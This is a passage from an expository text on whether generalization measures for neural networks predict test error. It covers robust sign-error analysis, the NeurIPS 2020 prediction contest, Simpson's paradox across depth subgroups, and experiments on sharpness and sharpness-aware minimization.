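Dziugaite and colleagues trained each of the 1,000 combinations with ten random seeds. They trained all networks with SGD with momentum, without dropout or weight decay. As in the 2019 study, they stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, but they computed it over the entire training set instead of estimating it from random batches. They dropped about 300 runs that did not reach this threshold.

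Each environment has ten seeds on each side, which gives 100 pairs of networks. The 1.6 million pairs therefore correspond to 16,000 environments, which matches the grid if every comparison is counted in both directions (depth 3 → 4 and depth 4 → 3). Reversing a comparison doesn't change its sign-error, so only 8,000 environments are distinct.

The 24 measures are modified versions of measures from 2019, mostly norms, margins and PAC-Bayes measures. Each now divides by the square root of the training set size (sometimes inside a logarithm), because that size varies. The list leaves out training speed, gradient noise and the worst-case sharpness measure that had the highest Ψ among the 2019 results described above. The only flatness measures included use random perturbations.

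The researchers also added a filter for noise in the test results. They estimated each network's error from m = 10,000 test pictures. If two networks' estimated gaps differ by D, their order is certainly right as long as each estimate is off by less than D/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, then puts the chance that the order is right at no less than about

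χ = (1 − 2e^(−mD²/2))²

A pair counts only if χ is above 0.5, and its weight is proportional to χ − 0.5. With 10,000 test images, pairs whose gaps differ by less than about 2 percentage points get no weight. The weight before rescaling is 0.03 for a difference of 2 points and 0.46 for a difference of 3 points, close to the maximum of 0.5.

Some environments have few usable pairs left after this step. To find them, the researchers calculated an effective number of pairs,

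(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which equals the ordinary number when all weights are the same. They discarded any environment in which it was below 12.

The threshold of 0.5 is stricter than it sounds because Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound. At an error rate of 15%, the difference between two networks' test errors has a standard error of roughly 0.5 points if the two estimates are independent, so a 2-point cutoff is about four standard errors. The filter probably removes many pairs whose order is fairly clear. However, the minimum of 12 pairs is easier to meet than it looks, because the 100 pairs in an environment come from only 20 networks. Two unusual networks on one side could supply 20 usable pairs, enough to meet the minimum.

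The filter improved many measures' average results but did not seem to change their maximum sign-errors, so test-set noise doesn't explain the complete failures.

### Results for each training setting

All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each one predicted the wrong direction for every usable pair in at least one environment. Because they all have the same score, Dziugaite and colleagues also report each measure's mean sign-error and its 90th percentile, the value that its sign-error stays at or below in 90% of environments. These figures differ a great deal between measures and between settings.

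Most measures correctly predicted the effect of training set size, which is that more data generally shrinks the generalization gap. Every measure has the number of examples in its denominator, but this doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because the numerator depends on the trained weights, which also change with more data. For some measures that multiply the layers' Frobenius norms (the root of the sum of a layer's squared weights), the numerator grew so much that the measure rose as the gap shrank. This happened mostly in small networks, such as those with two blocks and 200 channels. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same behaviour in 2019 with an analysis designed to look for it. Dziugaite and colleagues say they might have missed it if they had looked only at average sign-errors, which are usually low for this setting.

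The effect of depth was much harder to predict, and many measures failed in most depth environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better. One was a flatness measure, the random-noise version of the best sharpness measure from 2019. It worked well for changes from three blocks to four but failed completely for changes from four to five. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

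The results improve when only SVHN is used. Every measure still fails completely in at least one environment, but for many the 90th percentile of sign-error is much closer to zero, and path norm is right in all the depth environments that pass the noise filter. A PAC-Bayes measure based on the norm of the weights has a sign-error above 0.01 in only ten depth environments, all of which involve the widest networks (350 or 400 channels), the two lowest learning rates and the smallest training set. This detail helps theorists see where an idea breaks down, but the researchers found the pattern by looking at the failures, so new networks would be needed to confirm that the measure is reliable elsewhere.

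Only 328 of the 4,000 width environments (8.2%) passed the noise filter, because even the narrowest networks had far more weights than they needed and extra width hardly changed the gap. In those 328, every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1. In the discarded environments, any measure that changed greatly with width while the gap barely changed made a bad prediction, but a test of rankings cannot count that error. A reviewer suggested trying a broader range of widths, which would have given the measures larger differences to predict.

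Norm-based measures did better than the others for changes in learning rate. Nakai and colleagues, who use the same sign-error and a similar noise filter on corrupted images, found that many measures did poorly for these changes. For one architecture, the measures' mean sign-errors were close to chance or worse. The effects of changing weight decay, which the 2020 grid does not include, were easier to predict.

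### Why the two studies differ

The largest disagreement with the 2019 results concerns depth. Jiang and colleagues found measures that ranked networks of different depths very well on CIFAR-10, including path norm, which was right for about 97% of pairs. In the 2020 data, no measure was much better on average than a coin flip at ranking networks of different depths on CIFAR-10. Both results are averages, so the disagreement doesn't come from comparing a mean with a maximum.

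The studies sampled different populations of networks. Two thirds of the 2019 combinations used dropout, but none of the 2020 networks did. The 2019 networks had two, four or eight blocks, so every depth comparison involved at least twice as many blocks, while the 2020 grid includes steps of a single block. Jiang and colleagues also kept noisy pairs and analysed each dataset separately, whereas the main results of Dziugaite and colleagues combine CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Any of these differences could change how a measure and the gap respond to depth, and neither study isolates the reason for the disagreement. The disagreement is evidence that a measure that does well on average in one grid may not do so in another.

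Some results do agree. Path norm and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures had good averages in both studies, and spectral measures had poor ones.

Dziugaite and colleagues also criticise the 2019 study's conditional mutual information test. It resembles a worst-case test because it takes a minimum over choices of which hyperparameters to hold fixed, but for each choice it averages over all the values those hyperparameters can take. If holding depth and width fixed sorts the pairs into nine equally large groups, a measure that is perfectly informative in eight and useless in the ninth still scores 8/9, or about 0.89, for that choice. The robust sign-error would expose the failure in the ninth group.

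They also object that the score would fall to zero if every hyperparameter were fixed. In the published reviews of Dziugaite and colleagues, one reviewer defended this property as "not a bug but a feature". The reviewer argued that if we know everything about a network except the randomness in its training, repeated training should give about the same performance, which leaves nothing for the measure to explain. That is fair, but a cause and a mere correlate would then both score zero, so the result could not count for or against either.

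### Whether the worst case is too strict

The reviewers disagreed about the worst-case standard. One welcomed it as a good way to quantify the quality of a theory. Another saw no formal reason to prefer the maximum to the mean, and after reading the researchers' response still called the choice "only poetically justified" by the saying about the weakest link.

A maximum over thousands of environments is a severe criterion. If a measure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing completely in each environment, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of failing completely in at least one of 3,000 environments. A single complete failure would make its robust sign-error 1, the same as for a measure that fails everywhere. The maximum also tends to get worse as researchers test more environments, so a large study is harder to pass than a small one.

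Reviewers also objected that the result depends on how finely the researchers divide their experiments. Dziugaite and colleagues measured this effect in an appendix by merging environments. For example, they counted all changes from two blocks to three as one environment, whatever the other settings were. Some measures, including the PAC-Bayes flatness measure and path norm divided by the margin, had a robust sign-error of 1 in the main analysis but a much lower one after merging, even though the networks were the same. Merging cannot raise the maximum error, because the average of a group cannot exceed the error of its worst member.

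Averages have a weakness too. For example, one reviewer noted a surprising finding in the submitted version: parameter count, which ignores the learned weights, was the best measure on average.

How strict the test should be depends on the claim. An environment in which a quantity always moves the wrong way is a clear counterexample to the claim that the quantity explains generalization in this whole family of networks. Someone who is only choosing among models from a familiar recipe can accept an occasional failure, so the mean or the 90th percentile over the settings they plan to vary is more useful to them. Dziugaite and colleagues published their experimental records in the repository *robust generalization measures*, so others can apply a different cutoff to the same networks.

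### Tight bounds and correct rankings

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues study bounds on a model's error that are calculated only from the training set and the learned model, as many norm and margin bounds are. A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all data distributions. They prove that no such bound can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting, where models are flexible enough to fit many more examples than the training set contains.

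In a toy example, a network that can label 20 equally likely pictures in any way trains on ten of them and learns their labels perfectly. If the true labels of the other ten match the network's answers, its error across all 20 pictures is 0. If coin flips decided those ten labels instead, the network gets about five of them wrong, and its error is about 25%. The training set and the network are identical in both cases, so the bound must give the same number. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 percentage points either way.

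Knowing the learning algorithm could help, because some algorithms would be unlikely to produce that network in one of the two worlds. But Gastpar and his co-authors show that if an algorithm learns well on certain collections of distributions, no bound can be uniformly tight for it, even one designed for that algorithm.

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) narrow their earlier negative result by proving that tight bounds exist for an algorithm that is sufficiently stable on the distributions in question. Stable here means roughly that removing several training examples hardly changes the algorithm's loss. They also show that certain built-in preferences among solutions make an algorithm unstable and rule out tight bounds. They leave open whether any single quantity determines exactly when a tight bound exists.

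Neither tightness nor correct ranking guarantees the other. A measure equal to ten times the true gap plus three would rank every pair of networks correctly but would be useless as an estimate of the gap. Conversely, if a measure gives 10.9 and 10.2 points for two networks whose true gaps are 10.0 and 10.6, both values are within a point of the truth, but their order is wrong.

The two results also cover different conditions. In the toy case, a measure with the same value in both worlds cannot rank them by error either. But the 2023 theorem covers every possible data distribution, while Dziugaite and colleagues tested two image datasets and one training algorithm. A measure could rank networks reliably within that range without contradicting the theorem. The theorem therefore does not imply the failures in the 2020 study, which are findings about particular measures.

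Dziugaite and colleagues also ran a test that falls between ranking and tightness. They multiplied each measure by one constant, added another, and checked how well the result predicted the size of the gap, using the same two constants for all 1,000 combinations of settings. For each measure they chose the constants that gave the smallest worst-case error, and compared that error with that of a baseline that predicts the same gap for every network. Many measures beat the baseline, and path norm and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures were among the best. The comparison favors the measures, because the researchers fitted the constants to the same networks they used for scoring, and because the multiplier could be zero, so no measure could do worse than the baseline. Still, a measure with no consistent relation to the gap would have improved little on the baseline with the same two constants across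 so many settings.

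## A prediction contest and trends that reverse within subgroups

The 2019 and 2020 studies mostly tested existing measures. In 2020, several of the same researchers ran a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and invited anyone to propose new ones. Entrants submitted a program that computed a generalization measure from a trained network and its training pictures. Under the rules in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, the program had no access to the test pictures, the optimizer or the dropout rate, but it could read the depth and width from the network. It had about five minutes per network.

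The organizers trained 550 networks for eight tasks. Each task pairs one image dataset with one type of convolutional network, and the networks within a task differ in settings such as depth, batch size and dropout. As in the 2019 study, all the networks fit their training data almost perfectly. Entrants could download Tasks 1 and 2 with the results included. For Tasks 4 and 5 (there is no Task 3), they saw only their own scores on a leaderboard. The ranking used only Tasks 6 to 9, which stayed hidden until the end.

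The organizers scored each entry by its conditional mutual information with the generalization gap. They used the 2019 test, which takes the minimum over choices of which settings to hold fixed. Entrants usually report the result multiplied by 100, so the earlier example of 80% agreement would score about 28.

### The winning entry and its scores

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the entry that won. It multiplies two numbers. One is the Davies-Bouldin index, which is low when a network's activations form tight, well-separated clusters, one for each class. For two classes it uses the ratio

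(scatter of class 1 + scatter of class 2) / distance between the class centres

where the scatter is the typical distance of a class's pictures from their centre. If the scatters are 2 and 3 and the centres are 10 apart, the ratio is 0.5. If the centres are only 5 apart, it is 1. The index averages such ratios over the classes. Because it is a ratio, it does not depend on the overall scale of the activations, which differs from one architecture to another.

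The other number is the network's error rate on blended pictures. Natekar and Sharma averaged pairs of training pictures from the same class, pixel by pixel, and counted how often the network put the blend in a different class.

The table lists the scores of this product and of the mixup margin, another measure from the same team. The mixup margin estimates how far the activations of blended images are from the boundary between classes.

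| Task | Status | Pictures | Networks | Winning measure | Mixup margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| 2 | Public | SVHN | 54 | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| 4 | Development | CINIC-10, batch normalization | 96 | 31.79 | 43.22 |
| 5 | Development | CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 64 | 15.92 | 34.57 |
| 6 | Hidden | Oxford Flowers | 96 | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| 7 | Hidden | Oxford Pets | 48 | 12.59 | 21.98 |
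| 8 | Hidden | Fashion-MNIST | 64 | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| 9 | Hidden | CIFAR-10, altered copies added | 32 | 25.86 | 20.78 |

The winning measure averaged 22.92 on the hidden tasks, but it scored lower than the mixup margin on all four open tasks. Anyone choosing between the two by their open-task scores would have picked the one that did worse on the hidden tasks. Most of the winner's lead came from Task 6, which used flower pictures. Without that task, the winner would have averaged 15.9 on the hidden tasks and the mixup margin 14.7.

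Other teams' scores also varied widely between tasks. The measure in *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (Lassance, Béthune and colleagues, 2020) came third of 24 and scored between 2.28 and 16.23 on the hidden tasks. One of the team's earlier attempts averaged 32.6 on the public tasks but 0.37 on the development tasks. The fifth-place entry, described in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2020), measured how much random noise in one layer disturbs the next. It scored between 0.67 and 9.58 on the hidden tasks.

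Some of this variation comes from the tasks. The Fashion-MNIST networks all had test accuracies between 90.4% and 93.6%, so there was little difference between them to rank. Mouton also reports that the organizers considered measures based on altered pictures especially prone to overfitting. A given alteration suits only some datasets, and some of the networks had trained on altered pictures. The runner-up's entry, which tested networks on flipped, cropped and recoloured training pictures, scored 76% lower on the hidden tasks.

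Natekar and Sharma take their results to indicate that compact clusters help networks generalize. The contest is weak evidence for that, because no entrant changed how tightly a network's activations cluster to see whether its error changed, and half of the winning formula is an error rate on artificial pictures.

### Predicting test error with generated pictures

In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) took the idea of artificial test pictures much further. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They trained the GAN on the same pictures as the classifiers, generated a new labelled set and measured each classifier's accuracy on it. A network with 100% accuracy on its training pictures and 84% on the generated ones gets a predicted gap of 16 percentage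 points.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on six of the contest's tasks, skipping Tasks 6 and 7 because their small training sets made it hard to train a GAN. Predicting from the generated pictures beat the winning measure on all six tasks, and on four it beat every entry from the top three teams. It scored 62.62 on Task 1, where the winning measure scored 0.00, and 30.25 on Task 8, where the winning measure scored 9.24. They did not tune the GANs for the contest, but they suggest that the GANs' default settings may suit CIFAR-10 and similar pictures especially well.

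The success was surprising because GANs often reproduce only a small part of the variety in their training data. A partial explanation is that, in the activations of classifiers that fit their training data well, the generated pictures resembled the real test pictures more than the training pictures did, even though the GAN was not trained on the test set.

Testing a network on GAN-generated pictures is a useful way to estimate test error without setting aside data for a test set, but it doesn't explain why one network generalizes better than another. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) object in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that the method links no characteristic of the model to its generalization. A different GAN would change the prediction even if every weight in the classifier stayed the same. Yet on most of these tasks the method beat the contest's best entries on a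 score that the organizers adopted to find measures "causally informative of generalization".

### A trend that reverses at every depth

Measures that do describe the network have a different problem, which the following invented numbers illustrate. Nine networks differ in depth and learning rate.

| | Low learning rate | Medium learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | measure 7.0, gap 20 | measure 7.5, gap 19 | measure 8.0, gap 18 |
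| 9 layers | measure 5.0, gap 15 | measure 5.5, gap 14 | measure 6.0, gap 13 |
| 12 layers | measure 3.0, gap 10 | measure 3.5, gap 9 | measure 4.0, gap 8 |

The nine networks form 36 pairs. The network with the higher measure has the larger gap in the 27 pairs with unequal depths and the smaller gap in the nine pairs with equal depths. Kendall's tau is therefore (27 − 9)/36 = 0.5 for the pooled data but −1 at each depth. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

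The contest's score can fail to reveal such a reversal because it does not depend on the direction of a relation. With at most one setting held fixed, the measure in this table would score about 19, well above the runner-up's hidden average of 10.16.

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) looked for such reversals among the 150 networks of Tasks 1 and 2. They sorted the networks into subgroups by depth and examined how two quantities vary with test accuracy, without using the contest's score.

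One was the logarithm of the spectral norm, averaged over layers. Theories that bound the error by the size of the weights suggest that better networks should have smaller norms.

The other describes how a layer's stretching is distributed. A layer stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and the spectral norm is only the largest of them. Call the square of such a factor λ. In well-trained networks a few values of λ are far larger than the rest, and the density of values falls off roughly as a power law:

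density of values near λ ∝ λ^(−α)

With an exponent α of 2, values twice as large are four times as rare, and with an α of 4 they are 16 times as rare. A small α therefore means relatively many large values. Doubling every weight in a layer raises its spectral norm but leaves α unchanged, so α reflects the distribution's shape, not its scale. In Martin and Mahoney's theory, training builds up correlations in the weights, which lower α, and better networks should have a smaller α.

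When all the Task 2 networks were pooled, the more accurate ones had smaller spectral norms, which matched the first prediction, and larger exponents, which contradicted the second. The trends differed within the subgroups. The table gives Kendall's tau between each quantity and test accuracy, so a negative value means the quantity falls as accuracy rises.

| Task 2 subgroup | Networks | Spectral norm | Exponent α |
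|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 18 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 10 layers, one batch size | 6 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10 layers, the rest | 12 | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 13 layers | 18 | 0.01 | −0.74 |

At every depth, the exponent now fell as accuracy rose. The spectral norm's trend reversed in three subgroups, where the norm rose with accuracy, and disappeared in the fourth.

These subgroups are small. The contest's grid has 18 networks at each depth of Task 2, and the settings that Martin and Mahoney list for one of the two 10-layer subgroups allow only six. Six networks make 15 pairs, and a tau of 0.47 means that the two rankings agree on 11 of them. Of the 720 possible orderings, 98 would give a tau at least that high, so chance would produce one about one time in seven. The −0.87 for α is harder to attribute to chance, since only six of the 720 orderings would give a tau that low. In Task 1, where the subgroups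 have 12 or 24 networks, no trend reversed. The spectral norm rose with accuracy and α fell, both in the pooled data and in all six subgroups.

Martin and Mahoney also had a stake in the result because they developed the theory behind α. They introduced its plain average over layers as a measure of quality after a preliminary look at these same networks, so the contest data are not an independent test of that average. Their earlier measure multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest λ, and they argue that this corrects for the paradox. It did so on Task 2, where the measure fell as accuracy rose at every depth. On Task 1, however, it was nearly unrelated to accuracy in five subgroups (tau between −0.06 and 0.10), and in the sixth it rose strongly with accuracy (tau of 0.70), which is the wrong direction.

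### Results at a fixed depth

One of Martin and Mahoney's findings, that networks with a smaller α were more accurate, holds in all ten subgroups of the two tasks, though the relation was sometimes as weak as −0.10. The apparent support for the spectral norm does not hold in any subgroup. This agrees with the 2019 study, where the spectral bound ranked networks backwards for every setting, including depth. Task 2 may differ from the 2019 study on depth because the 2019 bound multiplies the norms of all layers and so tends to grow as layers are added, while Martin and Mahoney use an average.

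The margin measure of Mouton and colleagues also depends on depth, but in a different way. An input margin is the distance a picture must move in pixel space before the network changes its answer. The ordinary version had an average tau of only 0.24 with test accuracy across the eight tasks. Mouton and colleagues argued that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction along which real pictures hardly vary, such as the always-black border of a handwritten digit. They therefore let each picture move only along the three to eight directions in which the training pictures vary most. The average tau rose to 0.66, and the contest score on Tasks 6 to 9 averaged 27.03, above the winner's 22.92. Those tasks were public by then, but they did not use them for tuning.

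On the tasks where this measure worked well, it worked for changes in every setting except depth. In Task 1, the trend between margin and accuracy was different for networks with two convolutional layers than for networks with six. The margin is informative among networks of equal depth, but a shallow network and a deep one can have the same margin and different accuracies.

### Choosing the groups

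Martin and Mahoney point out that the pooled trend and the trend within subgroups can both be correct, depending on what one wants to know, and that the statistics alone don't settle which is spurious. For an engineer comparing finished networks of several depths, the pooled trend in the invented table is real and useful, because the measure ranks the networks correctly across depths. If the engineer has already settled on nine layers and is choosing a learning rate, the same measure will give the wrong answer every time.

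Whether the measure itself affects the gap is another matter. Depth is then a possible confounder, and the comparison should hold it fixed.

Finer grouping can also hide a real effect. Suppose that extra layers shrink the generalization gap only by widening the margins. Among networks with equal margins, depth would then appear to make no difference, even though adding layers does shrink the gap. The effect disappears because margin lies on the causal path from depth to the gap. Deciding what to hold fixed therefore requires some prior view of what causes what.

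Even where depth is the right variable to hold fixed, other confounders remain. In Martin and Mahoney's subgroup of six networks, dropout and weight decay still vary, and either could change both α and the error. Sorting the six by dropout rate as well would leave three groups of two.

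## Experiments that change sharpness directly

Sorting networks into groups removes only the confounders used to define the groups. Researchers can instead change a measure deliberately and see whether the error changes too. Sharpness is a natural candidate because some training methods are designed to lower it.

### Definitions of sharpness

Definitions of sharpness differ in which perturbations they count. Write ℓ(w) for the training loss at weights w, v for a change to the weights, and ρ for a small distance. Then

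worst-case sharpness = largest value of ℓ(w + v) − ℓ(w) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ

average-case sharpness = mean of ℓ(w + v) − ℓ(w) over random v with ‖v‖ = ρ

Near a minimum, worst-case and average-case sharpness both depend on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Moving a distance ρ in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λρ². Worst-case sharpness is therefore about ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Average-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times the mean eigenvalue, which is the Hessian's trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) divided by the number of weights. With two weights, curvatures of 10 and 2, and ρ = 0.1, the worst case is 0.05 and the average is 0.03.

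Adaptive sharpness limits the change to each weight relative to that weight's size, as does the measure with the highest Ψ in the 2019 study. In one version, each weight wᵢ can change by at most ρ|wᵢ|.

### Changing sharpness without changing the function

The large-batch observation described earlier comes from a 2017 study by Keskar and co-workers. Keskar's group thought that the noise in gradients from small batches (32 to 512 examples) helps the optimizer escape sharp basins, according to *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026).

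In the same year, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that anyone can make a network sharper without changing a single answer. Their argument uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The smallest two-layer example has one hidden unit:

y = b · max(0, a·x)

Multiplying a by a positive number α multiplies the hidden unit's output by α, and dividing b by α cancels the change. The network computes the same function, but its loss surface has a different shape around the new weights. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is ½(y − 1)². Taking α = 10 gives the following:

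| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ_max | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to both weights | 0.022 | 0.520 |
| Loss after raising both weights by 10% | 0.022 | 0.022 |

In a full-sized two-layer network, the same operation divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large λ_max. An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. For these networks that volume is infinite at every minimum, so it can't be used to rank them.

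The rescaling changes sharpness without changing the network's predictions, so the error stays the same. Similarly, in the support vector machine example, dividing the weights by 100 changed the norm but no prediction. However, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023) point out in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, would be unlikely to reach such rescaled networks. Among networks that people train in practice, sharpness could still reflect something that matters for generalization.

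Adaptive sharpness answers the rescaling argument by scaling the allowed changes with the weights. In the last row of the table, a 10% change to each weight has the same effect on both networks. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) credit Kwon and co-workers (2021) with adding a correction for rescaling to training.

### Training for flatness

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method for lowering sharpness, usually called SAM. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

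choose w to minimize the largest value of ℓ(w + v) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples and compute the gradient g at the current weights w. The gradient points uphill.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step, using the gradient from step 3.

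A valley with curvature λ helps explain why this favours flat regions. At a distance d from the valley floor, the ordinary gradient is λd, but the gradient from step 3 is λ(d + ρ). The extra term, λρ, is larger in narrower valleys, which makes it harder for the weights to settle in them.

Foret and colleagues replaced ordinary training with SAM on many image tasks and changed little else. Because SAM computes two gradients per update, they allowed the ordinary runs up to twice as many passes through the data. SAM still gave lower test error in all their comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes). It reduced a wide residual network's error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

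These results suggest that lowering sharpness reduces error. The researchers chose SAM because theory linked it to sharpness, applied it to otherwise matched networks, and the error fell as predicted. But SAM is a training setting, like batch size, so it could affect sharpness and error separately. One way to test this is to find conditions in which SAM still lowers sharpness and check whether the error still falls.

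### Flatter networks that were no more accurate

Kaur and colleagues found such conditions when they trained VGG-11, an eleven-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization. They used batches of 100 or 5,000 images and learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05, and stopped each run at 99% training accuracy. Increasing SAM's radius ρ lowered λ_max at both batch sizes. Test accuracy rose with batches of 100 but not with batches of 5,000, where larger radii could lower it slightly. Each result is an average over four random seeds. A 32-layer residual network without batch normalization behaved the same way.

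Changing the learning rate instead of SAM's radius led to a similar split. In a valley with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights leave the valley. In practice, large-batch training ends with λ_max close to this limit, which is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 40 for 0.05. Raising the learning rate therefore flattened the large-batch networks predictably, but beyond some point it did not improve test accuracy. With small batches, higher learning rates both lowered λ_max and raised accuracy, the pattern that made sharpness look like a cause.

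When Kaur and colleagues compared small-batch and large-batch networks with similar values of λ_max, the small-batch networks were still much more accurate. This comparison tested whether flatness might help only once λ_max is low enough, a possible objection because the large-batch networks were sharper overall.

The SAM result did not hold for the VGG-11 networks with batch normalization, where a larger radius raised accuracy at both batch sizes, although each setting had only one run. The experiments therefore don't establish that SAM fails with large batches in general, but they do rule out the claim that lowering λ_max is enough to lower the error.

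They are weaker evidence against λ_max having any causal role, because SAM could do some other harm with large batches that cancels a benefit from flatness. In the earlier example, where the gap equaled 2S + T, the rise in T outweighed the fall in S in a similar way.

### Many ways to change the same number

Kaur and colleagues lowered λ_max in several other ways. The table lists them next to the rescaling of Dinh and colleagues.

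| Change to the network or its training | λ_max | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale two layers | rises without limit | unchanged |
| Raise the learning rate, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Raise the learning rate, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Strengthen SAM, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Strengthen SAM, batches of 5,000 | falls | flat or slightly lower |
| Raise learning rate and batch size in proportion | falls | about the same |
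| Raise dropout from 0.1 to 0.7 | falls | falls |

The dropout result comes from a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. As the dropout rate rose, λ_max kept falling, but accuracy improved only up to a rate of about 0.2 and then declined. Unlike most changes in the table, batch normalization left λ_max nearly the same at most learning rates, but it made accuracy worse at low learning rates and better at high ones.

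No single figure for the effect of lowering λ_max fits all these rows. Under the definition given earlier, a causal effect is what happens when someone sets X to a value. Setting λ_max to 40 is ambiguous, because many different weight settings have that λ_max and their errors differ. Similarly, the health effect of losing ten kilograms depends on whether the person lost them through exercise or illness. "The effect of sharpness" may therefore have no definite value, although an experiment can estimate the effect of SAM or of a higher learning rate.

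The choice of definition adds to the problem, because SAM can lower different kinds of sharpness depending on the batch size. Wen and colleagues prove, for very small ρ and learning rates, that SAM lowers λ_max when each update uses the whole training set, but the trace of the Hessian when each update uses a single example. They also note that the theory behind SAM bounds the error by average-case sharpness, which depends on the trace. So large-batch SAM may fail to help because it flattens only the steepest direction. That would fit the results above, but the theorems don't cover batches of 100 or 5,000, and Kaur and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for the trace.

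A consistent response to many unrelated interventions would still be good evidence, because each procedure has its own side effects and these are unlikely to all move the error in the same direction. The results for λ_max in the table are not consistent in this way.

### Regularizers that made networks sharper and better

More recent experiments mostly use relative flatness, a measure for the last layer that rescaling between layers doesn't affect. Despite its name, a high value means a sharp minimum. With two classes and one training example it equals

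‖h‖² · ‖w₁ − w₂‖² · p(1 − p)

where h is the list of activations that enter the last layer, w₁ and w₂ are that layer's weights for the two classes, and p is the predicted probability of the first class.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained residual networks (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with and without common regularizers, training methods meant to improve generalization. They ran each version ten times, matching the runs so that starting weights and data order were the same across versions. Training accuracy in the table is test accuracy plus the reported gap.

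| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 22 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.25 | 93% | 83.5% | 4,876 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 64% | 62.9% | 4,156 |
| Altered copies of the pictures | 99% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Altered copies and SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 98% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

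The most accurate networks were also the sharpest by this measure, and SAM usually raised sharpness, though one would expect it to do the opposite. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how complicated a function the network has learned. In a simpler experiment, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Sharpness increased, since the boundary had less room to move before crossing a training point, yet every network classified all the test points correctly.

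The largest differences in the table, however, come from how closely each version fitted its training data. The researchers gave every version the same number of passes through the data and did not stop them at the same training loss. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as a network becomes more confident, from 0.09 when p is 0.9 to about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. This 900-fold difference is unrelated to how the network will treat new pictures. The four versions with values in the thousands are the ones that had not fitted their training data completely. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues left out altered pictures and fixed the final loss to avoid this kind of confusion.

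Comparing no regularizer with SAM at ρ = 0.05 is more informative because both versions had 100% training accuracy, though their final training losses could still differ. SAM doubled the sharpness and added seven points of test accuracy. But with ρ = 0.0025, SAM made the networks flatter and slightly better. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, SAM alone also raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while slightly lowering the Fisher-Rao norm, another measure unaffected by rescaling. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness doesn't always indicate poor generalization, and they call the causal relationship "unresolved".

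### Rewarding sharp solutions

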